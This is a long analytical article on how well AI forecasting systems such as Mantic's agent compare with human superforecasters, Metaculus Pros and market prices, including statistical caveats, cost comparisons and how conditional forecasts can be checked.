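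A score about level with Fable's is impressive for a model with 17 billion active weights, but 200 questions are too few to show that the two models are equally good. If we assume that the difference between their log scores has a standard deviation of 1 nat across questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.07 nats. Two models with identical test scores could then have a true difference of 0.14 nats in either direction, meaning that one typically puts 15% more probability on what happens. For most customers, a gap of that size would matter less than a fifteenfold difference in price.

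Fable's medium setting is also not its highest. A higher setting would let the model reason more before it answers, which would cost more and might improve its score. The result supports using Mantic's agent when someone needs a large number of forecasts, as in Mantic's table of S&P 500 companies. For one important decision, the price of a forecast hardly matters, and it would be better to compare the agent with the strongest system available at any price.

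Some features of the test may have favoured the agent or Fable 5.2. The questions came from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and Mantic's own platform, and those from Mantic's platform may resemble the questions the agent was trained on. The agent was also trained with Mantic's research tools, which would have been new to Fable 5.2 if it used them in the test. On the other hand, Mantic chose the starting date to suit Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff. If Fable 5.2 has a later cutoff, its training data may have included some of the answers.

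The cost comparison is per forecast and leaves out what Mantic paid for the training run, the dated databases, the 45,000 questions and the reference forecasts. If the ensemble had three members that each cost as much as Fable, and Mantic ran it once on every question in the pool, the reference forecasts would cost as much as 135,000 Fable forecasts. Each forecast by Mantic's agent saves fourteen-fifteenths of Fable's price, so Mantic would have to make about 145,000 of them to recover the cost of the references alone. Mantic's S&P 500 demonstration had 100,000 forecasts, so a company with many customers could reach that number quickly. A research group that wanted only a few thousand forecasts would spend less by using Fable than by training its own agent this way.

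The ratio of 15 can also change even if the models stay the same. The price of Fable includes Anthropic's profit margin, and both Anthropic and Thinking Machines can change their prices.

No outside group has yet published a repeat of the test. Any Tinker user can use Inkling 2 Small, and when Thinking Machines released the model, it planned to publish the weights a week later, once external safety testing was complete. The public forecasting recipe for Tinker is set up for other models, so an outsider would have to adapt it. Rebuilding Mantic's questions and databases would be harder. Testing the finished agent on new questions would be much easier, with the agent and Fable forecasting the same events before anyone knows the answers.

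## Comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters

Mantic tested both of its trained models against other models, not people. Most of the evidence on how AI forecasters compare with people comes from the Metaculus Cup, a contest anyone can enter; FutureEval, which compares bots with Metaculus's paid Pros; and ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters. All three collect forecasts before the answers are known, which rules out most of the leaks that make backtests hard to trust.

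### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup runs each season, with 50 or 60 questions about current events and a prize pool of $5,000 (Metaculus, 2026). *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) reports that Mantic came eighth out of 549 contestants in summer 2025, the first time a bot had made the top ten. Mantic came fourth out of 539 that autumn. It made the top ten again in spring 2026, but two people came first and second, and Preseen's bot came third.

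Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus that July put the chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Cup at only 15%. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, the bot cassi with 557 and Mantic with 533. The order changed before the end. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) reports that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time. Two AI systems finished ahead of all the human entrants, of whom there were more than 600. Mantic was one of the two, according to the Russian-language site Eclibra. The other was probably laertes, and it is unclear which came first.

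These fields are smaller than they look, because most entrants answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 23rd in autumn 2025, both overall and among the 42 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone above that bot was therefore among those 42, so Mantic's fourth place overall was also fourth out of the 42. By the same reasoning, its eighth place in summer 2025 was eighth out of about 51.

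Coverage matters this much because Metaculus ranks forecasters by total points. Its usual measure, the peer score, compares a forecaster's log score on a question with everyone else's, so the average entrant gets 0. In a tournament of 50 questions, someone who averages 20 points on half of them finishes with 500, behind someone who averages 13 points on all of them and finishes with 650. If Metaculus averaged points instead of adding them up, a person who got lucky on three questions could win.

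Frequent updating can be worth even more. The ordinary peer score is an average over the whole time a question is open. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and on the tenth day news raises the right forecast from 40% to 95%. A bot updates that day, while an equally good human who checks the site once a week updates seven days later. If the event happens, the bot outscores the human by 100 × ln(0.95/0.40), or about 87 points, on each of those seven days. Averaged over the 30 days, that is a lead of about 20 points on this question, more than the leader of the summer Cup was averaging per question.

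The Cup's ranking combines good judgment with two separate advantages, answering every question and updating forecasts every day. Mantic's customers would want a forecasting service to do both.

A high place in the Cup may also reflect some of the crowd's judgment. People can copy the median forecast of Metaculus users as easily as bots can, but only after Metaculus reveals it. Across the site, that median averages 14.8 peer points per question, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. At that rate, it would earn 740 points over 50 questions, more than laertes had on 20 August.

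Luck also has a large effect on the final order because there are so few questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot contest, the confidence interval around Mantic's average implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 41 points from question to question. If its Cup scores vary as much, luck would typically move its total over 50 questions by nearly 300 points. On 20 August, only 128 points separated first place from fifth.

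Mantic's record over several seasons is better evidence than any one result. An average entrant among 50 committed entrants would have about a 1 in 600 chance of making the top ten four seasons in a row, so Mantic is almost certainly better than the average committed entrant. It is less clear whether Mantic is as good as a superforecaster, because most of the Cup's contestants are amateurs, according to Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of bots and people. De Neufville regards the Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to a strict head-to-head test.

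### Bots against Pros

FutureEval is a stricter test. Metaculus picks ten Pros for their forecasting record and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so the bots gained no advantage from constantly updating afterwards.

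Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten bots. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros didn't answer, to avoid picking bots that were just lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

The head-to-head score for each question is

100 × ln(b/p),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. If the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. An average of −20 means that the bots typically put about 18% less probability on the outcome than the Pros did.

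| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability on the outcome, compared with Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 9% less |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 | 1% less |
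| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to +6.1 | 0.3% less |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart 93.5% of the time.

The first four results show no trend, and the intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The result for the fourth quarter of 2024 is also less comparable than the others because the "team" was a single bot, as Metaculus explained at the time. But the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck.

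Thinking Machines' March post described the top systems as approaching superforecaster level, a claim that went beyond the evidence available at the time but turned out to be about right. The latest finished comparison had the bots 20 points behind. The contest in which they nearly closed that gap was still running, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) did not report its results until September.

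In the spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about once in a hundred seasons if each team were equally likely to win each question. The bots' average score was still nearly as good because many of their wins were by larger margins. This may be because the Pros gave slightly more confident forecasts, which tend to win by a little and lose by a lot.

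In spring, nine of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot. Mantic, which came fourth among the 173 bots over all 297 questions, averaged 12.9 peer points on the 99 questions it shared with the Pros. The Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Mantic's interval ran from 4.7 to 21.1, so it might be as good as some of the Pros, but it finished behind all ten in the same season that it made the top ten of the Cup. By summer, only four Pros beat every bot, and bots held four of the top ten places.

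The bot team nearly matched the Pro team even though its members were weaker, probably because combining forecasts helps most when they are independent. The bots worked separately, but the Pros had read each other's forecasts, so each of them already had much of the benefit of the group. The best bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team by itself, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Anyone who buys forecasts from one company gets something closer to −4.5.

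Only the best bots forecast nearly as well as the Pros. Adding more bots to the team makes it worse, because the additional ones are less accurate. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the best bots had been in 2024.

FutureEval is limited to questions that resolve within a few months, and three days per question is less time than professionals might spend for a client. It also isn't purely a test of people against machines, since Pros use language models too, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

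### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them "dataset questions" and half "market questions". A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and forecasters see a recent market price with each one.

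The scores are on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and being certain and right every time scores 100. In September 2026, the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8, according to Harford. Members of the public averaged 62.8 and language models with no special preparation just over 61. Even the superforecasters' score was closer to 50 than to 100. Someone would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

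The index has to adjust for difficulty because people and machines answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the code for the market questions. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's average Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the same questions. It then adds C, the average Brier score of the market price over all the market questions. If d is the difference, the index is

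100 × (1 − √(C + d)).

In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their questions, and the market had 0.1003. This gave the superforecasters a d of −0.0173 and an index of 75.6. The leading AI system, made by the company Cassi, had a d of −0.0220 and an index of 76.6. Cassi's lead of one index point is equivalent to less than 0.005 on the Brier score. The 95% intervals for d overlap almost completely, running from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi.

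Because C changes as questions resolve, index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though they had made no new forecasts. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that the AI was well behind.

Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI models in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched superforecasters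 on dataset questions in May, and Cassi had since passed them on market questions. The one-sided p-values for the difference from superforecasters in overall score were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system.

The human data in this comparison is limited. It comes from 39 superforecasters who made all their forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. AI systems had answered as many as 3,076 market questions, none of which the superforecasters had answered. The institute acknowledges that the statistical link between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time.

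Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research from Tetlock's tournaments found that teams did better than individuals. This is a fair criticism, although the score of 68.9 is for the median of the group's forecasts, which is normally more accurate than a typical member's forecast. The company also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really questions about data. AI has an obvious advantage on such questions because it can look up and process many figures.

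Another objection is that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. A superforecaster raised this in a survey that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of outscoring them. The chance that at least one does so is 88%. But luck is a less convincing explanation when systems from several companies reach about the same level, as they had by July.

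Dominus checked whether the difficulty adjustment was unfair to the superforecasters. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market itself is uncertain, so an unusual mix of questions could distort the result. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, so the adjustment for the market questions seems sound enough. However, no adjustment can show how the same people would do in 2026 with two more years of practice and better tools.

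The institute planned to ask superforecasters for new forecasts in autumn 2026. No results appear to have come out by early December, and many of the questions will take months to resolve after the forecasts are collected.

### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean equal

A significance test is used to judge whether luck could easily explain a difference. If it could, the forecasters may be equally good, or the comparison may be too small to tell them apart. The Pros' 8.9-point lead in late 2024 also wasn't statistically significant, but nobody took it to mean that bots had caught up.

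Cassi's one-sided p-value of 0.41 on ForecastBench means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would put Cassi at least this far behind 41% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally good. Google DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a score about one standard error below the superforecasters'. The institute counts that system as indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but the best single guess is still that it is a little worse.

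Showing that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes takes a different test. Someone first decides how large a gap would matter, then checks that the confidence interval, usually 90%, lies entirely within that limit in both directions. Suppose a gap of 5 head-to-head points would matter, meaning that one team typically puts 5% more probability on what happens. The spring 2026 interval, about −4.3 to +1.8, is within the limit, but the summer interval, about −5.5 to +5.0, extends past it. The summer result is closer to zero but is weaker evidence of equality because the scores varied more.

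Neither season would meet a limit of 2 points. Based on the spring figures, showing that the gap is that small would take several hundred shared questions, even if the true gap were zero.

Whether AI matches human forecasters also depends on who is being compared. A team of the ten best bots has roughly matched a team of ten Pros on questions about events a few months ahead. The evidence that a single AI system matches a single superforecaster comes mainly from ForecastBench, whose forecasts date from 2024. No contest has compared an AI system with a team of superforecasters who discuss a question for weeks and keep revising their answer.

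### Did training produce these results?

The contest results are mostly evidence about general-purpose models and the harnesses built around them. Mantic says its Cup results up to autumn 2025 came from off-the-shelf models, so its training did not contribute to them.

It is less clear whether Mantic entered a trained model in 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that, as of May, the company had not used its ensemble containing the trained gpt-oss-120b in live contests. Mantic could have started using it in time for the summer Cup. The trained Inkling 2 Small can't have taken part, because its underlying model came out after the contest ended.

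Other entrants reached a similar level with off-the-shelf models. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot contest, runs several research tools at once and then uses commercial models to make the forecast. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final step.

The harness has also become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a Metaculus bot with a single simple prompt and OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173. Metaculus estimates that a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Mantic's March results also suggest that the harness matters.

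Some trained models are near the top of ForecastBench. Torchcast, a company whose three entries led the early ranking on dataset questions in July, told the institute that it combines commercial models with models it has trained. Lightning Rod, the company that produced *Future-as-Label*, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that its small trained model scored within the superforecasters' margin of error. This is the company's own reading of the table, and a wide margin is easier to fall within. Still, the result suggests that training can bring a small model to a level that otherwise requires a much larger one, as Mantic's November test also found.

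None of these contests isolates the effect of training, because entrants differ in their models, tools and prompts. Mantic could measure that effect by entering the same harness twice in FutureEval, once with the trained model and once with the original. About 300 questions would probably be enough to detect a gain as large as the one Mantic reported in March.

### Sceptics and converts

Good Judgment remains unconvinced that language models are as good as its superforecasters. It has not found them to be so in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Its main concern is that benchmark questions differ from those that decision makers ask, which often involve new situations and little data. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is right about the difference, and none of the three contests measures how well models forecast on the questions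 decision makers ask.

In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. He still sees faults in the models, including overconfidence, mistakes with probability and missed connections, but he notes that people have the same faults. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest in AI forecasters doing well.

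In July, Alexander judged the best people and the best bots too close to separate, with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. By November, he considered it settled that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander 2026). "Equals" is a reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, but "beats" rests on the Cup, which had few questions and mostly amateur opponents. The bots have still not won a season of the stricter contest against the Pros.

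AI forecasters have improved faster than most people expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. By September 2026, the gap between AI and the superforecasters was a tenth of a point.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that good forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. Alexander disagrees with them in general but has no decisive answer to this argument. He expects the next year or two to show who is right.

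The results so far fit both views, since both allow for AI reaching the human level. If bots were soon beating the Pros by 10 points a season, Kapoor and Narayanan would be wrong. A score that stayed near zero would be harder to interpret, because people are improving with help from the same models. In an experiment with 991 participants, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Pros who use the latest models could keep up with the bots for years, even if people working without AI fell far behind.

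## Market prices, distant dates and conditional questions

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with professionals on contest questions, which mostly ask whether something will happen within a few months. Mantic also has other uses in mind, and its S&P 500 demonstration forecasts company results more than a year ahead under different scenarios. According to Prediction Desk's *An AI Just Beat 99% of Human Traders*, Mantic also works with traders in traditional financial markets, who might care which politician leads Japan because that could move bond yields. An accurate forecast doesn't help a trader if the market price already reflects it.

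### AI forecasts against market prices

When many people trade a contract, anyone who spots a mistaken price can profit by correcting it, so the price becomes hard to beat as a forecast. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared prediction-market prices with forecasts from a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system forecasts each question ten times, running new searches each time, and a supervising agent looks up facts on which the forecasts disagree. Because Alur and colleagues found language models too cautious, a formula then moves the final probability away from 50%, for example from 60% to 67%.

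In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, this system was about as accurate as superforecasters. A harder test used 322 well-traded markets on politics, economics and AI that resolved in April and May 2025. The system forecast each market from five dates, making 1,610 forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Two-thirds market price, one-third AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

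The system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. For example, if the price implies a 40% chance and the system forecasts 70%, the mixture gives 50%. A trader who relied on the system alone would therefore tend to overvalue the contract. The 95% interval for the system's weight in the mixture runs from 12% to 47%, but it may be too narrow because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

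On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.075, better than the market price's 0.097. However, Alur and colleagues had given the system the price, and without it the system scored 0.085. They warn that showing prices can hide differences in skill that matter on subjects without a market. Few of the questions a company might ask have a well-traded market.

As Lightning Rod warns, leakage can distort any backtest against market prices, because the model may see later information that the traders did not have. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained such information. They also ran a small live test in August 2025, which leakage could not affect. On the 64 markets that closed within eleven days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell which was more accurate. Leakage could also have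 distorted Mantic's backtest against Polymarket, which Thinking Machines' November post mentions.

The models in the Bridgewater study are more than a year old, and better ones may have closed the gap. How hard the market is to beat also depends on the question. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but had systematic errors in some important areas. Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good calibration alone doesn't make a market informative.

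Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the 2026 midterm elections, which found that, for most of the campaign, markets did no better than statistical forecasts based on polls and other indicators. Markets did better only near election day, when the polls were out of date. An AI forecaster may therefore have more room to improve on prices months before an event than in the last few days.

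### What a trading record would have to show

The mixture above suggests that a forecaster could make money from some of its disagreements with the market price even if it is less accurate than the market. Costs could also wipe out the whole advantage of a more accurate forecaster. Alur and colleagues left costs out of their comparison, but they note that a real trader could not ignore them.

A claim of trading profit from AI forecasts needs a full record to support it. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the accounts lost money. Some of the winners will have been lucky. If 1,000 people each make ten even-money bets by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will win all ten, and that person is the most likely to report the result.

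A convincing record would list every trade with its time, price and size, and someone other than the trader would confirm it. It would cover all the trader's accounts and strategies, including abandoned ones, and subtract fees and other costs. It would also need many unrelated events. Suppose a trader buys contracts at 50 cents on events that have a 54% chance of happening. The average profit is 4 cents, but each contract gains or loses 50 cents. It takes about 620 independent bets for the average profit to reach twice its standard error. If costs reduce the average profit to 2 cents, it takes about 2,500 bets.

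Large bets also move the price against the bettor, so a profit on hundred-dollar bets doesn't show that a fund could make the same return on millions.

### Dates more than a year away

The S&P 500 forecasts are about 2027, and most companies will not report full-year results until early 2028. Mantic's published tests cover forecasts made no more than about ten weeks ahead. ForecastBench's July 2024 round included questions about dates as late as 2050, but Alur and colleagues could score only events that resolved by June 2025, eleven months after the forecasts. Some of the superforecasters' answers from that round have now had more than two years to resolve. The AI systems that match the superforecasters are much newer. By December, a system that made its first forecast in March 2026 can have live results only for forecasts made up to nine months ahead.

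Backtests cannot properly test current models on long-range questions, because each question has to start after the model's knowledge cutoff and resolve before today. FutureSearch estimates that a model's cutoff is typically six to twelve months old. If it is twelve months old, a nine-month question must start in the first three months after it, and a two-year question is impossible. The nine-month questions would also cover almost the same period, so a single war or recession could affect most of the answers. Testing an older model allows longer questions, but the results are weak evidence about the model a customer would use.

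Training has the same limit. Mantic's March training questions covered sixteen months, so none could have looked further ahead than that, and most probably looked ahead much less. A model might still learn habits from questions about the near future that help with more distant ones, such as starting from how often similar things have happened. But it might also learn to expect little change before a deadline, which is a good rule over ten weeks but works poorly over ten years.

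Mantic could get some evidence earlier by also asking its agent for revenue in each quarter of 2027, because it could score the first forecasts that spring. It would have to forecast the same events from several dates to measure how fast accuracy falls as the time to the event increases. Comparing one-month questions with one-year questions would not measure this, because people ask about different subjects over different time spans.

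### How much uncertainty is left to remove

Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks, like Kapoor and Narayanan, that good forecasters may already be nearly as accurate as possible. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, measured by the square root of the average squared error.

Alexander disputes this in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so even a large advance in forecasting looks small there. On Metaculus, the Pros' average Brier score is 0.13 better than the score for answering 50% to everything, while the sports markets' advantage is 0.04. This comparison somewhat overstates the Pros' skill. If 30% of the events on Metaculus happen, answering 30% every time already improves the score by 0.04, which leaves 0.09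 for the Pros' knowledge of particular events, still about twice the sports figure.

Alexander then guesses how good AI forecasting could get by looking at three earlier leads: the markets' lead over simple models in Reeves's study, the very strong forecasting team Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters, and chess programs' lead over human champions. If a market of skilled traders gave 50% to an event that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which lead he uses. He admits that much of the arithmetic is guesswork, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%.

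A gain of four points is larger than it sounds. Imagine that a calibrated forecaster looks at many questions priced at 50%, and answers 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the questions where it said 64%, and 36% from those where it said 36%. Its average answer for events that happen is therefore

0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%.

The four-point average comes from 14-point moves, some in the wrong direction. Together, these moves lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23. At the top of Alexander's range, the forecaster would answer about 75% or 25%, and the score would fall to 0.19.

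These estimates describe current events, and distant events could be harder or easier to forecast. Chance events have more time to affect a company's revenue in five years than in five weeks. But Alexander argues that some long-range questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, may depend mainly on facts about technology and economics that a good enough analyst could work out now.

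The record on AI progress suggests that today's forecasters are not such analysts. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI did. One surprise proves little, but chance would produce errors in both directions, so repeated underestimates suggest a shared mistake. The same mistake could also affect forecasts of 2027 revenue for companies that sell AI or the equipment it needs.

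### What the S&P 500 demonstration contains

Mantic's demonstration combines 500 companies, two measures (revenue and earnings per share), 50 scenarios and two assumptions about each scenario:

500 × 2 × 50 × 2 = 100,000.

Each is a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event does or does not happen. Thinking Machines' post shows each forecast as a bar, blue if above the company's baseline forecast and red if below. Prediction markets rarely offer such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. An AI forecaster can answer them as easily as any other question.

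Scoring them is harder. Each scenario either happens or doesn't, so one of its two assumptions will turn out false. The forecasts made under that assumption, 50,000 or half of the total, can never be scored.

The other half provide less evidence than 50,000 independent forecasts would. If each scenario has a 20% chance, about ten will happen, which leaves 10,000 forecasts to score that assumed a scenario would happen and 40,000 that assumed one wouldn't. Assuming that an unlikely event won't happen changes little, so most of the 40,000 should be close to the baseline and mainly test ordinary forecasting. The 10,000 are a better test of conditional forecasting, but they concern only about ten scenarios and the same thousand company results. If the agent misjudges what a recession does to consumer spending, it will be wrong about hundreds of companies at once.

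Conditional forecasts may be worse than ordinary ones. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected steady improvement, but thought that models in November 2026 were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

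### Checking that the forecasts fit together

Some errors show up before anything happens. Suppose the scenario is a recession with a 20% chance, and the agent expects a company's revenue to be 80 if it happens and 105 if it doesn't. The baseline must then be

20% × 80 + 80% × 105 = 16 + 84 = 100.

If the agent's separate baseline forecast is 110, at least one of its numbers is wrong. The check works with expected values (averages over all possible results), but not with medians. For example, if revenue is sure to be very near 80 in a recession and very near 105 otherwise, the overall median is close to 105.

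Two further checks work without a forecast of the recession itself. The baseline must lie between the two conditional forecasts, so if one bar in Mantic's chart is blue, the other bar for the same company, measure and scenario must be red, and vice versa.

The three revenue figures also imply a probability for the scenario. In the example it is (105 − 100) / (105 − 80), or 20%. If another company's forecasts were 95 with a recession and 101 without one, and its baseline were 98, they would imply a 50% chance of the same recession. Mantic's table contains a thousand such estimates for each scenario, one for every company and measure, and they should all agree. The estimates are unreliable when the scenario barely affects a company, because a small rounding error then changes the result a lot. Among companies that the scenario affects strongly, a wide spread would mean that the agent had assumed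 different probabilities of recession in different rollouts.

Researchers can measure a contradiction between probability forecasts by the betting profit it guarantees, as Andrews and Sarkar did for stock returns. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a forecaster fails a check if that profit is at least 0.01 in an automated market with a subsidy of $1. Giving the two parties in a presidential election a combined chance of 110% is about enough to fail. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in probability can be a large difference in odds.

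For Mantic's table, the agent could forecast the chance that revenue exceeds 100. If its forecast is 10% with a recession and 70% without one, and it puts the chance of a recession at 20%, its overall forecast has to be 58%.

### Why "if" does not mean "because"

Forecasts can pass all these checks and still mislead someone making a decision. Suppose the same company has revenue of 80 in a recession and 105 otherwise, and the new scenario is that the central bank cuts interest rates sharply. The bank does this in 80% of recessions and 5% of the time otherwise, and the cut has no effect on the company's revenue.

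| | Sharp rate cut | No sharp rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this scenario | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of recession, given the scenario | 80% | 5% |
| Expected revenue | 0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 105 = 85 | 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 105 = 103.75 |

The conditional forecasts differ by almost 19, although the cut has no effect on revenue, because the recession both lowers revenue and makes the bank more likely to cut. The forecasts are consistent, since 20% × 85 + 80% × 103.75 is again 100, and they correctly answer the questions asked. Even if the cut raised revenue by 2 in every case, expected revenue with a cut would still be only 87.

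An investor who hears that the bank has cut rates should expect lower revenue, because the cut is a sign of recession. A central banker deciding whether to cut would be badly misled by the same two numbers. Conditional forecasts are therefore more useful to people who will react to an event than to people who can choose whether it happens. Alexander gives the example of a bad economy that helps the opposition win an election and then persists afterward. A forecast of a weak economy if the opposition wins therefore doesn't mean that its victory would cause the weakness.

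One remedy is to ask more conditional questions, such as what the company earns if there is a recession and the bank cuts. With a recession, the company earns 80 whether or not the bank cuts, and without one it earns 105 either way, which shows that the cut has no effect. Experts told Alexander that an AI forecaster could do this with many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people. Forecasting every combination for Mantic's whole table would turn 100,000 forecasts into about 100 million, which would be expensive even if the agent costs little to run.

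Choosing the conditions also takes judgment. The forecaster should hold fixed things that come before the event, such as a recession that leads to a rate cut, but not the event's consequences. If a new tariff causes a recession, comparing recessions with the tariff to recessions without it would hide much of the harm. If the forecaster leaves out an important common cause, making more forecasts won't correct the error. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this method, but knows of no study of how well it works.

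### Tests of conditional and causal forecasts

The simplest way to test Mantic's table is to wait until some scenarios happen, then compare the forecasts that assumed them with the agent's baselines. If a recession comes and the company earns 82, the conditional forecast of 80 was much closer than the baseline of 100. If the agent understands conditions, its conditional forecasts should be more accurate than its baselines in these cases, because they assumed something that turned out to be true. Mantic could run the same test on past scenarios, although the short period after a model's cutoff limits how many will have happened. The test would need many unrelated scenarios, because adding more companies doesn't make up for having only ten scenarios.

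The agent's ordinary revenue forecasts, which serve as its baselines, can be compared with stock analysts' published estimates. If the baselines are worse than those estimates, the agent's scenario forecasts have a poor starting point, but the scenario forecasts could still be useful to someone who wants only the direction and rough size of a change.

The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new benchmark for conditional questions, with results due a few months after November 2026. Causal forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can rerun 2027 without the rate cut. For these, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game and replay it many times with and without one changed decision. The average difference is the true effect, which they can compare with an AI's forecast. They can also ask the same AI ordinary and conditional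 questions about the game to see how much accuracy it loses on each kind.

Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal questions should be much different there. They might differ because a game has fixed rules that a model can learn from the manual. There is no manual for how interest rates affect company earnings, so a forecaster has to work out which background conditions matter and what follows from them.
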